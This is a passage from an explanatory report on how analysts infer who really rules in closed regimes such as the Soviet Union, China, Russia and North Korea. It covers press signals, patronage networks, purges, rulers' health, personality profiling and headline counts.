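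Rush also recommended rereading old newspapers once the outcome was known. He cited *The Ritual of Liquidation* (1954), Nathan Leites and Elsa Bernaut's book on the Moscow trials of the 1930s, at which Stalin's former comrades confessed to invented crimes, as an example of historical work based on such evidence. Hindsight makes it easy to find wording that seems to foreshadow an official's fall. The search is more useful if it also covers quiet years, because it then shows how often the same wording appeared when nobody was in trouble.

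### How analysts read the Chinese press

American analysts used much the same approach on China, where for most of the Mao period they had little else to go on. Alice Miller describes the method in *Valedictory* (2018). She worked from 1974 to 1990 at the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated foreign media. In *Decoding Beijing* (2025), she told the interviewer Liu that 30 to 35 people there analysed all the communist countries, with four or five of them covering China.

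Miller takes her premises from Alexander George, a political scientist who had analysed Nazi propaganda during the Second World War. The premises are that a regime's leaders use the media as an instrument of policy, coordinate what appears in them, and control it all centrally. If these are true, an analyst can infer the leaders' purposes from the text. The analyst first establishes the "line", the leadership's agreed position on a subject, then looks for departures from it. A departure may mean a change of emphasis, a coming change of line or a disagreement among the leaders, and the text alone often doesn't show which.

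Set phrases make departures easy to spot. In 1964 the premier, Zhou Enlai, called for "four modernizations", and the Chinese media always listed them in the same order, with agriculture first and industry second. In February 1981 industry moved to first place and stayed there. Miller was convinced that the change was deliberate because the new order was so consistent. No official ever explained it, so analysts with a complete file of newspapers could date the change to the month but still had to guess the reason.

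An analyst also has to know how much authority a text carries. In *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, an editorial outranks an article signed "commentator", so the same threat against a neighbouring country is more serious in an editorial. The "editorial department article" ranked above both, and the party reserved it for the most sensitive questions in the communist world. The paper has hardly used that form since it published one on Mao's theory of the "three worlds" on 1 November 1977, so an analyst can infer almost nothing from its absence in a dispute today. "Commentator" articles were also uncommon before the 1970s, so an analyst has to judge each text against the paper's usual practice in that decade.

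The party had a second press for its own officials. Miller contrasts the two by what the party controlled:

- In the public media it controlled the content but let anyone read it. These texts announced decisions and told people to support them.
- In the "internal" media it restricted the readership but allowed franker content. These texts gave officials news and competing opinions before a decision.

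*Reference News*, an internal digest of translated foreign reports, had a larger circulation in the 1970s than *People's Daily*, so "internal" did not always mean secret. It is now openly available. But the division between internal and public texts seriously limits what outsiders can learn about who holds power, because a public text normally shows what the leaders decided and omits the argument that came before.

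Sometimes the argument reached the public press anyway. In 1978 *Guangming Daily* ran a seemingly abstract front-page article about practice as the sole criterion of truth. About three weeks later Deng Xiaoping said that the party should test Mao's ideas in the same way. Hua Guofeng, the party chairman, insisted in a speech that nobody could keep some parts of Mao's thought and throw away the rest. Miller told Liu that other leaders published their views over the following months, and that in December a Central Committee meeting praised the discussion of practice. These texts are much better evidence of conflict than a capital letter, because they show two named leaders on opposite sides and an outcome that went against the man with the higher post.

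Another of Miller's examples is closer to Rush's hidden messages. Around that time, Chinese history journals began to argue that the first emperor, Qin Shi Huang, had unified the country but also made mistakes. *People's Daily* then called for a balanced view of him. Miller concluded that the articles were really about Mao and wrote in a report that they were meant to prepare for an open judgement of his record. The party issued one in 1981. Because she wrote the report beforehand, her interpretation is more persuasive than one made with hindsight, but we cannot tell from a single success how often such articles have no hidden meaning.

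### Miller's case for reviving the method

By 2018 few people still read official texts this way. Western scholars could interview Chinese officials and academics, and there was far too much to read. In 1970 China published 42 newspapers and 21 magazines; by 2015 it published 1,906 newspapers and 10,014 magazines. Many of these publications had to make money, their journalists had professional ideals, and experts openly disagreed about policy in print. These changes seem to undermine George's premises.

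Miller replied that the party had loosened its control of the commercial press but kept it over the papers that matter for politics. An analyst can largely set aside the sensational magazines and go on reading *People's Daily*. Reading fewer texts also reduces the risk of finding patterns that are due to chance. She also argued that *People's Daily* is an authentic source. Its statements may be false, but the party certainly chose to publish them, whereas nobody can say where most stories about the leadership in Hong Kong magazines come from.

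The case in 2024 rested more on necessity. *Studying China in the Absence of Access*, a volume of lectures by Fewsmith, Fingar and colleagues that includes Miller's, proposes going back to the tools of the 1960s and 1970s because China is closing again. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor 2024), published in the CIA's journal, likewise warns that Beijing has redoubled its efforts to keep information from potential adversaries. Reduced access increases the need for the old method but does not make it more accurate.

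The evidence on the method's accuracy is encouraging but thin. After the war George compared his unit's inferences with Joseph Goebbels's diaries and other captured German records, and Miller says George found a high correlation. For China she credits the method with detecting the early tensions between Moscow and Beijing and the signals that came before the opening to the United States, but she gives no matching list of failures. When Liu asked whether she had ever gone back to check her unit's analysis, she said "not systematically", though she sometimes compared it with memoirs, which often agreed.

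The method also needs large files and people who know them well. Without the files, an analyst can't tell whether a phrase is new or he just hasn't seen it before. The United States government no longer has Miller's old unit. The government stopped circulating translations of Chinese media to the public in the 1990s because of copyright, and Miller says that policymakers later assumed Google Translate would be enough.

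A recent essay by an analyst who writes as Pixy, reprinted in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* (2025), shows how difficult it is to read official texts for hidden messages. Pixy traced the use of the idiom "smash pots and sell steel", which means selling everything to get out of trouble. It appeared in quotation marks in a government document on local debt at the end of 2023, and Pixy wondered whether Xi Jinping had used it himself. Local officials took it up, and it spread on social media in late August 2024. A month later Beijing gave local governments more financial help, and the phrase became much rarer in official texts.

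Pixy asked whether the authorities had let the phrase spread to prepare people for the new policy. They may have, but desperate local finances would explain both the complaints and the rescue even if nobody intended a signal. The later disappearance of the phrase is even less informative, since officials had less reason to talk about selling assets once help had arrived. Pixy also warns that a colourful expression may be an official's imitation of Xi's style rather than a quotation from him.

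Analysts are also limited to what the party publishes and when. In April 2019 the party journal *Qiushi* printed part of a speech that Xi had given more than six years earlier, in January 2013. Pixy argues that if outsiders had been able to read it at the time, they would have understood that he was a very different leader from his predecessors.

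## Tracing appointments, purges and policy reversals

Even a party that can hold back a speech for six years can't easily hide who runs a province, because the officials there have to know whose orders to follow. Outsiders can also learn more from an appointment than from a place in a line-up, since somebody else usually wanted the post. A politician who regularly gets his own people into important jobs and other people's policies reversed has real authority over those matters, whatever his title. The hard part is working out which politician is behind each appointee and each policy.

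### Mapping patrons and clients

A patron-client tie is a bond in which a senior figure advances a junior one in return for loyalty. Nobody announces such ties, so analysts reconstruct them from careers:

1. List every post the official has held, with the dates and his immediate superior in each.
2. Mark the periods when he worked directly under the suspected patron. Living in the same city doesn't count.
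3. Check whether his promotions came soon after the patron gained a say over those posts, especially if he jumped over more senior people or followed the patron to a new city.
4. Check what happened to him when the patron lost ground.
5. Estimate how many such links would turn up by chance.

The last step matters because a long-serving boss will have worked with a large part of the elite. Khrushchev ran Ukraine for most of the period from 1938 to 1949. Suppose that 30% of the officials senior enough to become ministers had served there (an invented figure), and that five of ten new ministers had done so. Ten names drawn at random would include five or more such men about 15% of the time, so the appointments could look like a Ukrainian takeover by chance. Scholars now use statistics to make this kind of comparison across whole elites.

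The main error is to mistake acquaintance for loyalty. The CIA's *Resignation of Malenkov* (1955), a CAESAR study finished seven months after Malenkov lost the premiership, records that he and Khrushchev both worked in the Moscow party organisation in the early 1930s. They served together on the military council of the Stalingrad front and were both Central Committee secretaries from 1949 to 1953. Anyone who went by shared postings alone would have listed them as allies. Real ties can also break. Khrushchev promoted Leonid Brezhnev for years, but Brezhnev helped overthrow him in 1964.

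### The circular flow of power

A Soviet general secretary could use patronage to protect his own job, a mechanism the American historian Robert Daniels called the "circular flow of power". The general secretary used the Secretariat to choose the party secretaries who ran the regions, although regional committees formally elected them. These secretaries largely controlled who went to the party congress as delegates. The delegates elected a Central Committee that included many of these secretaries, and the Central Committee confirmed the general secretary in office. After enough years, he answered to a body full of people who owed him their jobs.

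Harris (2009) describes the sources of Stalin's power as "much described and little studied", and summarises the usual account of his rise: Stalin gave party secretaries security of tenure, and they voted for him at congresses. Such a bargain lasts only while the leader keeps his side of it, and Khrushchev arguably stopped doing so. In 1961 he introduced rules that forced regular turnover on party committees, and in 1962 he split most regional party organisations in two, so many secretaries lost half their territory. The Central Committee that approved his removal in 1964 had been elected under his leadership.

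It is also unclear how much the final vote matters. The Central Committee saved Khrushchev in 1957, but ICPP (1980), a comparative survey of political parties, notes that many writers treat the committee's choice of leaders as a formal endorsement of a decision already made elsewhere.

### Malenkov's resignation, February 1955

On 8 February 1955 the Supreme Soviet heard Malenkov's letter resigning as premier. He blamed his inexperience and admitted guilt for the poor state of agriculture. CIA analysts compared this explanation with his career and judged it "not fully true". He had been responsible for aircraft production during the war and for agriculture from 1947 to 1953, while Nikolai Bulganin, who replaced him, had no more experience at that level. Malenkov also credited the Central Committee with a cut in peasants' taxes. The analysts thought this was probably false, and that somebody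 wanted to separate him from a reform for which the peasants were grateful.

The letter hardly touched on the quarrel over consumer goods. A few days earlier, *Pravda* had printed a speech in which Khrushchev compared people who underrated heavy industry to Bukharin and Alexei Rykov, both executed under Stalin in 1938. Including that charge in the letter would have meant calling the outgoing premier a traitor. But a secret Central Committee resolution of 31 January reportedly accused him of a "rightist deviation" in favour of light industry, of having been under Beria's influence, and of trying to seize complete control of the party and government.

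Some analysts doubted that the consumer programme was Malenkov's, since the Soviet press presented every policy as a joint decision. The best evidence that it was his came in October 1953, when the ministers Anastas Mikoyan and Aleksei Kosygin praised only Malenkov when discussing consumer goods and mentioned Khrushchev only when discussing farming. They could safely have thanked "the Party and Government" for both. Malenkov had announced the programme to the Supreme Soviet and apparently never put it to the Central Committee. Khrushchev took his farm plans to the Central Committee, whose members' support he would later need.

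The two men differed most clearly on agriculture. Malenkov had told the 1952 party congress that the grain problem was solved "definitely and finally", and he wanted higher yields from existing fields and better pay for peasants. In February 1954 Khrushchev called the grain crop inadequate. He got the Central Committee to approve ploughing 13 million hectares of new land, a target it raised to 30 million that August. This was close to a conflict case, and Khrushchev won it a year before Malenkov resigned.

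Defence is harder to judge. In March 1954 Malenkov said that another world war would destroy civilisation, but by April he had returned to the standard claim that it would destroy only capitalism. The 1955 budget raised defence spending by 12% and cut the allocation to light industry by 16%. Even so, the CIA study suggests that all the leaders privately knew what a nuclear war would do to both sides.

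The appointments mostly favoured Khrushchev. In November 1953 he had gone to Leningrad for the meeting that removed Vasily Andrianov, the city's party boss and supposedly Malenkov's protégé. After Malenkov resigned, Nikolai Shatalin, who was close to him and had handled party appointments, left the Secretariat for a post on the Pacific coast. But the analysts could connect only two of the four new deputy premiers to Khrushchev. The culture minister lost his job, perhaps because of his links to Malenkov, but his replacement had also once been considered a Malenkov protégé. The analysts warned that many of the changes probably reflected a search for competent managers, and that reading them all as factional would be misleading.

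They concluded that Khrushchev was now the most powerful leader but couldn't yet decide policy or appointments alone, and that Malenkov had fallen because a majority of his colleagues gradually turned against him. On The Black Vault, a website that hosts declassified documents, a summary of a 1958 CAESAR paper likewise describes Khrushchev as "number one" without the full support of the Presidium. The revolt of 1957 supports this view. The circular flow of power, at least in its simple form, can't have decided the matter in 1955 either. Party delegates had elected that Central Committee in October 1952, when Malenkov was the senior secretary under Stalin, and no congress had met since. Some members may have backed Khrushchev because he would control their next job, even though they didn't owe him their present one.

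The policy reversal was also smaller than the speeches implied. Planners had always intended light-industry investment to jump in 1954 and then rise by only 13% in 1955. Agriculture and housing kept their priority, and Moscow became more conciliatory abroad, signing a treaty on Austria in May. The CIA analysts argued that Malenkov was practised at adapting to a changing party line and could have changed his policies if they had been the only problem.

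Khrushchev later took up much of what he had attacked. At the 1956 congress he said that war was no longer inevitable, and in 1960 he announced plans to cut the armed forces by about a third. According to another CAESAR summary on The Black Vault, by June 1963 he was trying to keep the arms build-up from further harming economic growth while others pressed for more defence spending. An observer in 1955 could have correctly worked out who had won, but would have been badly wrong about the next nine years if he had also inferred that the winner believed in putting arms and heavy industry first. This fits Conquest's argument that Soviet leaders used policies as weapons.

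### Putin and Medvedev, 2008–2012

The Russian constitution barred Vladimir Putin from a third consecutive term in 2008. His aide Dmitry Medvedev became president that May and immediately made Putin prime minister. Medvedev had the formal authority to command the armed forces, direct foreign policy and dismiss the government, including Putin. Outsiders argued throughout his four-year term about whether he had any real authority.

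| Appointment or decision | Pointed to | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Sechin and other Putin aides took senior government posts, May 2008 | Putin | A prime minister normally picks his own deputies |
| Medvedev's classmate Konstantin Chuychenko took over the Kremlin's control directorate, 2008 | Medvedev | A president normally picks his own staff |
| Parliament lengthened future presidential terms from four years to six, late 2008 | Putin | Medvedev would also have gained if he had won a second term |
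| Medvedev sacked Yuri Luzhkov, Moscow's mayor since 1992, September 2010 | Medvedev | The new mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, had run Putin's government staff |
| Russia abstained when the UN authorised force in Libya, March 2011 | Medvedev | Putin may have left the question to him |

Libya came closest to a case of conflict between Putin and Medvedev. Putin compared the UN resolution to a medieval call for a crusade, within hours Medvedev called such language unacceptable, and Russian policy did not change. But Putin spoke four days after the vote, so outsiders did not know whether he had opposed Russia's abstention beforehand or only disliked the bombing that followed.

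American diplomats in Moscow wrote in a 2008 cable, which WikiLeaks later published, that Medvedev played Robin to Putin's Batman. Others took him more seriously. In the summer of 2011, Igor Yurgens, who ran a think tank linked to Medvedev, was still publicly urging him to seek a second term. Medvedev told the Financial Times that June that any leader in his position must want to run.

On 24 September 2011 Medvedev proposed to the congress of United Russia, the ruling party, that Putin should return as president. Putin said they had agreed years earlier on who would do what. If that was true, Medvedev had been a caretaker. If they made it up to spare Medvedev's dignity, he had wanted another term and given way to Putin. Both versions imply that Putin had the final say over who held the presidency, the country's most valuable appointment.

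Medvedev may still have made real decisions on matters that Putin cared less about or was content to delegate. The later reversal of some of these decisions suggests how much they depended on Putin's tolerance. Medvedev removed criminal penalties for libel in December 2011, but parliament restored them in July 2012, when he was prime minister and led the majority party. In 2014 Russia also dropped the permanent summer time that he had introduced.

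### What a purge means

When an official is removed, outsiders often can't tell who had the power to do it. The ruler may be strong enough to get rid of a rival or too weak to protect an ally. Foreign observers drew both conclusions about Xi Jinping from the fall of Zhang Youxia, China's top general.

Observers can correctly identify who was behind a purge and still misjudge his future. The CIA analysts attributed Melnikov's removal in Ukraine to Beria, which made Beria look stronger, but he was arrested only two weeks later.

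The best single clue to who wanted a personnel change is usually who gets the vacant job. If it goes to a client of the ruler's, the ruler probably wanted the change. If it goes to somebody else's client, he may have had to accept it, even if he signed the order. When Medvedev dismissed Moscow's mayor, Luzhkov, for losing the president's confidence, it looked like a show of strength, but one of Putin's senior officials then got the job. If the successor has no clear ties, the appointment is weak evidence either way.

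It also helps to see who announces an official's fall and who visibly takes part in it. Khrushchev's trip to Leningrad to see Andrianov removed is better evidence of power than a signature on a decree, because a defeated leader can be made to sign. All the members of the Presidium reportedly signed the resolution against Malenkov, and CIA analysts wondered whether Malenkov himself had signed it.

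The charges against a purged official may point to the next target. In December 1954 the Soviet authorities announced the execution of Viktor Abakumov, a former security chief who had been in prison since 1951, and said that he had falsified the "Leningrad case". This almost certainly meant the 1949 purge of that city's party leaders, which most observers believed Malenkov had organised to replace them with his own men. The charge therefore threatened Malenkov, who was now premier and resigned less than two months later. Corruption charges are much less informative, because they fit almost any motive and in many regimes are true of almost everybody.

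How quickly a leader can remove officials is also a rough measure of his strength. *The USSR Oligarchy or Dictatorship* contrasts earlier purges with Khrushchev's time, when expelling even a local party secretary took months of manoeuvres and excuses. Stalin did not need to move so slowly in the late 1930s, when he destroyed most of the Central Committee elected in 1934, although by then he had controlled party appointments for over a decade. The historian E. A. Rees describes an account in which Stalin was responding to a move to replace him as general secretary with Sergei Kirov, the Leningrad party chief. If that account is right, Stalin began the purge because his position was insecure, and by the end nobody was left who could threaten him.

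## Judging a ruler's health and character from a distance

Analysts can infer a ruler's aims from a purge only if he was well enough to order it. Governments therefore study whether foreign leaders are healthy enough to make decisions and how their character is likely to shape those decisions. Health and character matter most where few people hold power. The political scientist Rose McDermott told Voice of America that illness can affect the stability of authoritarian governments in particular, and that medication can also impair a leader's judgement.

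### Diagnosis without an examination

Analysts compare recent film and photographs of a ruler with older ones. A dragging leg and a weak arm on the same side suggest a stroke, while a tremor and a shuffling walk suggest Parkinson's disease. Slurred speech can be caused by several illnesses, drink or bad dentures. Gaps in his public schedule may mean he is working less, but they are weak evidence on their own. A gap in 2020 set off false rumours that Kim Jong Un had died.

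A visiting medical specialist is a useful clue to a ruler's health because his field narrows down the illness. *VIP Health Watch*, a CIA article by Maxfield and Greger from the late 1960s, describes a case that began on 2 July 1964, when a London newspaper reported that Dr David Wallace, a world-famous urologist, had cancelled his appointments and left for Bucharest. Romania had competent urologists and boasted of its medical care, so the analysts supposed that somebody at the top was seriously ill. Their files showed that the country's ruler, Gheorghe Gheorghiu-Dej, had undergone surgery for a bladder polyp of a kind that often returns and becomes malignant. He looked healthy and they had no direct evidence that he was the patient, but they reported the possibility to the White House. He died of cancer eight months later.

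Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, began to miss important gatherings in about 1964, which could have meant illness or disgrace. In February 1967 CIA analysts wrote that he was ill, not in political trouble, and would probably die soon of heart or circulatory disease. He died on 31 March, but of cancer. The wrong diagnosis hardly mattered politically, because the analysts had explained his absences correctly. His death was also not very hard to predict, since he was 68, weighed 300 pounds, drank heavily and had diabetes and high blood pressure.

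Other forecasts failed. After the Italian president, Antonio Segni, had a stroke in August 1964, a person close to him reported that he would be dead by nightfall, and CIA publications reported that he had only hours to live. A month later he was sitting up in bed and talking. He did resign that December, so a forecast that he would leave office could have been correct. The agency also missed some illnesses altogether. According to a 1979 CIA article quoted in a Federation of American Scientists note, it had been "entirely unaware" of Golda Meir's lymphoma, even though she had it for more than 12 years and led a democracy with a free press.

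The forecasts for Mao Zedong show how little a diagnosis can reveal about power. An April 1962 paper listed by The Black Vault argued that he might have a serious disorder that could soon lead to his death, retirement or overthrow. About five years later, Maxfield and Greger wrote that he had hardened arteries and Parkinson's symptoms and had suffered at least one stroke. They considered his outlook poor for the next three to five years and wondered whether others would take power from him. Mao lived until September 1976. Between the two papers, he had launched the Cultural Revolution and brought down his presumed successor, Liu Shaoqi.

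People inside a regime also act on forecasts of a ruler's health. Maxfield and Greger claim that Indonesia's communists launched their failed coup of 1965 too early because a Chinese doctor had wrongly given President Sukarno a week to live. Historians still dispute who was behind the coup, so this account is uncertain. But when officials expect a ruler to die, they start looking for his successor, and he can lose authority before his health affects his work.

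### Brezhnev, Andropov and Kim Jong Il

Leonid Brezhnev fell ill after meeting President Ford in Vladivostok in November 1974, and that winter he disappeared from public view for about seven weeks. Western newspapers speculated that he was dying or losing power, but he stayed in office for almost eight more years. By the end of the decade, television viewers could hear him slur his words and see him walk stiffly. In Baku in September 1982, he read several minutes of the wrong speech before an aide handed him the right one.

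CIA doctors followed Leonid Brezhnev's case, and FAS lists him among the leaders in a 1979 article. Western services could easily tell that he was ill, but had much more trouble predicting when he would leave office and who would succeed him. In a March 1971 study summarised by The Black Vault, the CIA judged that Andrei Kirilenko had "many of the requisites" to be the next leader, but he never got the post.

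Brezhnev's illness seems to have moved some of his authority to others, but not all of it. In 1977 he forced out Nikolai Podgorny, the head of state, and took the post himself, so he still had power over the top jobs more than two years after his first long absence. His control over foreign policy is less clear. In December 1979 KGB chief Yuri Andropov, defence minister Dmitry Ustinov and foreign minister Andrei Gromyko pressed for sending troops into Afghanistan, and Brezhnev approved. His approval resembles the rubber stamp in Aghion and Tirole's model, but he was reportedly angry about the murder of the Afghan leader Nur Muhammad Taraki, whom he had recently embraced in Moscow, and may have wanted to intervene anyway.

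Andropov's kidneys failed within months of his taking power. Visitors in the summer of 1983 saw aides supporting him, and he made no public appearances after August. When he missed the parade on 7 November, Soviet officials blamed a cold. Western governments could tell that something was badly wrong, but not how long he would live. He died on 9 February 1984.

Andropov was too ill to attend the Central Committee meeting of December 1983, but several officials he favoured won promotion there. He had apparently kept his authority over appointments after he could no longer appear in public. But Arkady Volsky, one of his aides, later said that Andropov had added a passage to his written speech proposing that Gorbachev chair the leadership in his absence, and that somebody removed it before the members received their copies. If that is true, it is an unusually clear case of Andropov losing a conflict,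 and it concerned the question that mattered most to his colleagues. However, Volsky's story became public only when Gorbachev was already in power, and outsiders in 1983 could not have known about the missing passage.

Kim Jong Il missed the parade for North Korea's sixtieth anniversary on 9 September 2008. American officials told reporters that day that he might have had a stroke, and a day later South Korea's intelligence service told members of parliament that he was recovering from one. The regime denied that he was ill. In October it released undated photographs of him with a military unit, but the foliage behind him looked too green for the season. After Kim died in December 2011, the French neurosurgeon François-Xavier Roux confirmed the stroke, saying he had treated Kim for it in Pyongyang in August 2008 and had found him in a coma.

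Outside observers had less evidence about who was running North Korea after Kim Jong Il's stroke in August 2008. On 26 August the government announced that it had stopped disabling its Yongbyon nuclear plant on the 14th, at about the time of the stroke. This could have meant that the generals were taking over, but a healthy Kim might well have done the same in retaliation, because Washington had just let pass the first date on which it could have taken North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Kim's brother-in-law, Jang Song Thaek, reportedly handled much of the daily business that autumn. Kim reappeared in April 2009, thin and limping, and in September 2010 the regime gave high military and party posts to his son Kim Jong Un. Because the son was in his twenties and had no following of his own, his promotion suggests that Kim still had the final say, though the stroke seems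 to have made the succession urgent.

### From Langer to Post

During the Second World War the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a study of Adolf Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor. *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* lists medical reports, defectors' accounts and the recollections of people who had met Hitler among Langer's sources. According to Daniel Tsao (2021), in *In Memoriam*, Langer correctly predicted that Hitler would become more paranoid and vindictive as he lost the war, and that suicide was the most plausible outcome. This prediction is the field's most famous success, but Tsao, who heads the CIA centre that now does this work, says that people ask whether every cornered autocrat will "do a Hitler" and that it rarely happens.

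Nathan Leites shifted the study of leaders from their childhoods to their beliefs. In *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), he tried to reconstruct the rules that Bolsheviks believed governed politics, such as when to push forward and when to retreat. In 1969 Alexander George turned the idea into a set of questions that analysts could ask about any leader. *Introducing the American Women Political Leaders' Operational Codes Dataset* (Kesgin and McCormick, 2025) describes the modern version, in which software analyzes a leader's verbs to score five beliefs about the political world and five about how to act in it.

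Suppose a leader attributes 150 actions to other people in his speeches, 90 of them cooperative and 60 hostile. His score for how friendly he thinks the world is would be the cooperative share minus the hostile share, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If he attributes another 50 actions to himself or his own side, his score for how much control he thinks he has would be 50 out of 200, or 0.25.

Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who joined the CIA in 1965, founded the unit that made profiling a regular service. He hired anthropologists and other social scientists as well as clinicians, and wanted the profiles to help negotiators know what to expect. His unit prepared studies of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat for the Camp David talks of 1978, stressing Begin's attention to legal detail and Sadat's concern for his place in history. President Carter said afterwards that he "wouldn't change a word". His praise carries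 weight because he had just spent 13 days with both men, but it doesn't prove the profiles were accurate. Tsao admits that doubts about the validity of such profiles have persisted since Langer's time. He also recalls that one study of a major world leader came out on the day the leader died, after Post had fought for a long time to publish it.

### Leadership Trait Analysis

The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed the most widely used method for scoring a leader's personality. Leadership Trait Analysis assumes that the more often leaders use certain kinds of words, the more strongly they have the matching trait. A coder goes through a leader's answers to interviewers and calculates a percentage for each of seven traits. Take three invented sentences:

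*I closed the border, and the plan succeeded. Our brave army will defend the coast. The neighbours perhaps want peace, but I doubt their promises.*

| Trait | What the coder counts | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in ability to control events | Share of verbs in which the speaker or his group takes the initiative ("closed", "defend") | 2 of 5, 40% |
| Need for power | Share of verbs that show an attempt to control or influence others ("closed") | 1 of 5, 20% |
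| Self-confidence | Share of "I", "me" and "my" in which the speaker is in charge or wins approval (the first "I") | 1 of 2, 50% |
| Conceptual complexity | Words that admit shades of grey ("perhaps"), as a share of these plus categorical words such as "certainly" | 1 of 1, 100% |
| Task focus | Words about getting things done ("plan"), as a share of these plus words about people's feelings and relationships | 1 of 1, 100% |
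| Distrust of others | Share of references to outsiders that express suspicion ("their promises") | 1 of 2, 50% |
| In-group bias | Share of references to the speaker's own group that praise it ("our brave army") | 1 of 1, 100% |

Hermann asks for at least 50 answers of 100 words or more, on various topics, so three sentences are far too few. The analyst then compares the leader's scores with those of a norm group of other leaders, usually calling a score high if it is more than one standard deviation above the group's average. For example, a score of 43% for belief in control is high compared with a group that has an average of 35% and a standard deviation of 5 points, but ordinary compared with a group that averages 41%.

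The choice of comparison group therefore matters, yet Kesgin and McCormick complain that researchers have rarely disclosed who is in it. They scored speeches by 52 American women in national politics and found a stronger belief in their ability to control events than in the existing, mostly male groups. The largest open collection, Schafer and Lambert's *Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL)*, draws on over 54 million words, but its leaders are mainly Western men, so it may be a poor baseline for a North Korean leader.

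Hermann expects leaders who score high on both belief in control and need for power to challenge limits on what they can do, and those who score low on both to work within those limits. The scores could therefore help analysts judge whether a ruler would tolerate being a figurehead.

### How well the profiles have done

Hermann compared her profiles of leaders with ratings by journalists and former officials who had dealt with them, and reported a high average correlation of 0.84. But the raters may have relied on the public image that the interviews had helped to create. In a 1980 study she related the traits of 45 heads of government to their countries' foreign policies. This was a harder test, but it still explained behaviour that had already happened. Later work on Tony Blair has the same problem, because its finding that he strongly believed he could control events came after he had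 taken Britain into Iraq.

Few profilers have published forecasts. In December 1990 Post told Congress that Saddam Hussein was a rational calculator who could withdraw from Kuwait if he saw a way to survive with his power intact, but would fight if cornered. Saddam stayed and fought, but the forecast would have fitted a withdrawal equally well. In 1991 Hermann, David Winter and two colleagues did better by publishing profiles of George Bush and Gorbachev with predictions, and then a follow-up on how the predictions had fared, though they judged the results themselves.

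Ghost-writers are a bigger problem in closed regimes. Hermann prefers spontaneous answers because aides write most speeches. Operational code researchers mostly use prepared speeches, which they think reveal more about a leader's beliefs. Both can be right about an elected politician who gives hundreds of interviews. But the only public remark North Koreans heard Kim Jong Il make in a broadcast was a single sentence in 1992. A profile based on his published works could describe his writers instead, and a profile of a figurehead could describe the people who control him.

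Language models make the coding cheaper but don't solve this problem. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) re-examines a 2025 study in which Birkenmaier and Lechner compared several kinds of software for finding personality traits in German politicians' speeches, posts and interviews. The model DeepSeek-V3, prompted with a few examples, did best on a score that penalises both false labels and missed ones. Birkenmaier and Lechner then used only that model for the rest of the analysis, so their study doesn't show how much the findings depend on that choice. A high score also shows only that the software labels text correctly, which doesn't establish that the politician has the trait.

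### What a profile adds to the question of who rules

A conflict case is useful only if outsiders know what the ruler wants. Trait scores help only a little, because a high need for power doesn't show whether a ruler wants a particular treaty. His policy positions are more useful. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues claim in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026) that language models can now locate these positions in texts better than experts can. But texts contain only the positions that the ruler or his writers chose to declare, and Soviet leaders often declared positions for tactical reasons.

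To judge a leader's power by whether he got what he wanted, an analyst needs evidence of what he wanted other than the decision itself. A 1957 CIA study listed by The Black Vault inferred Soviet leaders' temperaments from their part in policy disputes. If an analyst uses such a profile to identify what Khrushchev wanted in those same disputes, and then concludes that he got his way, the argument is circular.

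The test also weakens quickly when the observer is unsure what the ruler wanted. In the earlier example, a policy reversal against the ruler's wish had a 40% chance under a figurehead and a 4% chance under a dominant ruler, a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose the observer is only 70% sure that the ruler opposed the reversal, and that if he wanted it, it had a 50% chance under either hypothesis. The chances become 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 43% for a figurehead and 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 17.8% for a dominant ruler. The ratio falls to about 2.4, so a profile that is wrong three times in ten removes most of the reversal's value as evidence.

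## Measuring elite power with text statistics and network analysis

Personality profiles depend on guesses about what a ruler wants. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by counting things they can observe, such as how often newspapers name a leader, who appears beside him and whose former colleagues win promotion. Because a count follows a stated rule, someone else can apply it to the same newspapers and should get the same number. Nobody could check Åslund's judgments of Russian officials by their seats in this way, because he gave no rule for weighing one meeting against another. Researchers can also apply the rule to years when nobody doubted who was in charge and use the results as a baseline.

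### Counting names in newspapers

China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies the Chinese press, counted front-page headlines in *People's Daily* after rumours spread that Xi Jinping was losing power. It compared a little over six months of 2025 with the same period in 2023 and 2024. Xi's headlines had fallen by 14% since 2023, but he still had about 3.30 times as many as the premier, Li Qiang, down from about 4.07 times in 2023. These figures imply that Li's own count rose by about 6%, so most of the narrowing came from Xi's decline.

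The group attributed the drop in Xi's headlines mainly to the party calendar. Coverage following the October 2022 party congress, together with a Central Committee meeting in February 2023, had raised his total for early 2023. Another Central Committee meeting was due in the second half of 2025 and might raise his count again. The number of front-page photographs, which the group used as a second indicator, differed little between 2023 and 2025.

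The calendar explained less than the researchers had hoped. Their follow-up, Lingua Sinica's *Xi Jinping* (2026), reports that Xi appeared in close to 600 headlines over the whole of 2025, down 21%, and that his photographs fell by 19%. He still had more than three times as many headlines as Li. The researchers now suggested that Xi had travelled less. *People's Daily* prints a separate article for each foreign leader he meets, so he loses several headlines whenever he skips a summit.

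These clusters also make it hard to tell a real change from chance. If headlines appeared independently of one another, a fall in the yearly total from about 760 to 600 would be far outside the normal range, because chance would typically produce a difference of only about 37 (the square root of the two totals' sum). If headlines always appeared in batches of six, the typical difference would be about 90, and the same fall would be much less remarkable. The quarterly figures are even weaker evidence of a change. Lingua Sinica counted 177 headlines for Xi in the second quarter of 2024 and 157 a year later, with incomplete data for June 2025. Even without clusters, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 20.

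Comparing how a newspaper covers two leaders at the same kind of event helps control for differences in their schedules. When Xi attended the 2024 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, *People's Daily* printed nine pictures of him over three editions. Li went in his place in 2025, and the paper printed three pictures of him. Its 8 July report on Li ran below articles on technology and Tibet. This comparison is better evidence than the yearly totals that the paper was not promoting Li as a rival.

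*People's Daily* shows whom the central leadership wants to publicise. Jaros and Pan (2017), in *China's Newsmakers*, looked instead at 21 provincial party newspapers, which provincial leaders control directly. They used software that recognises names to search 1.95 million articles from the 18 months before Xi took over in November 2012 and the 18 months after. For each person they calculated

share = mentions of that person ÷ mentions of all people.

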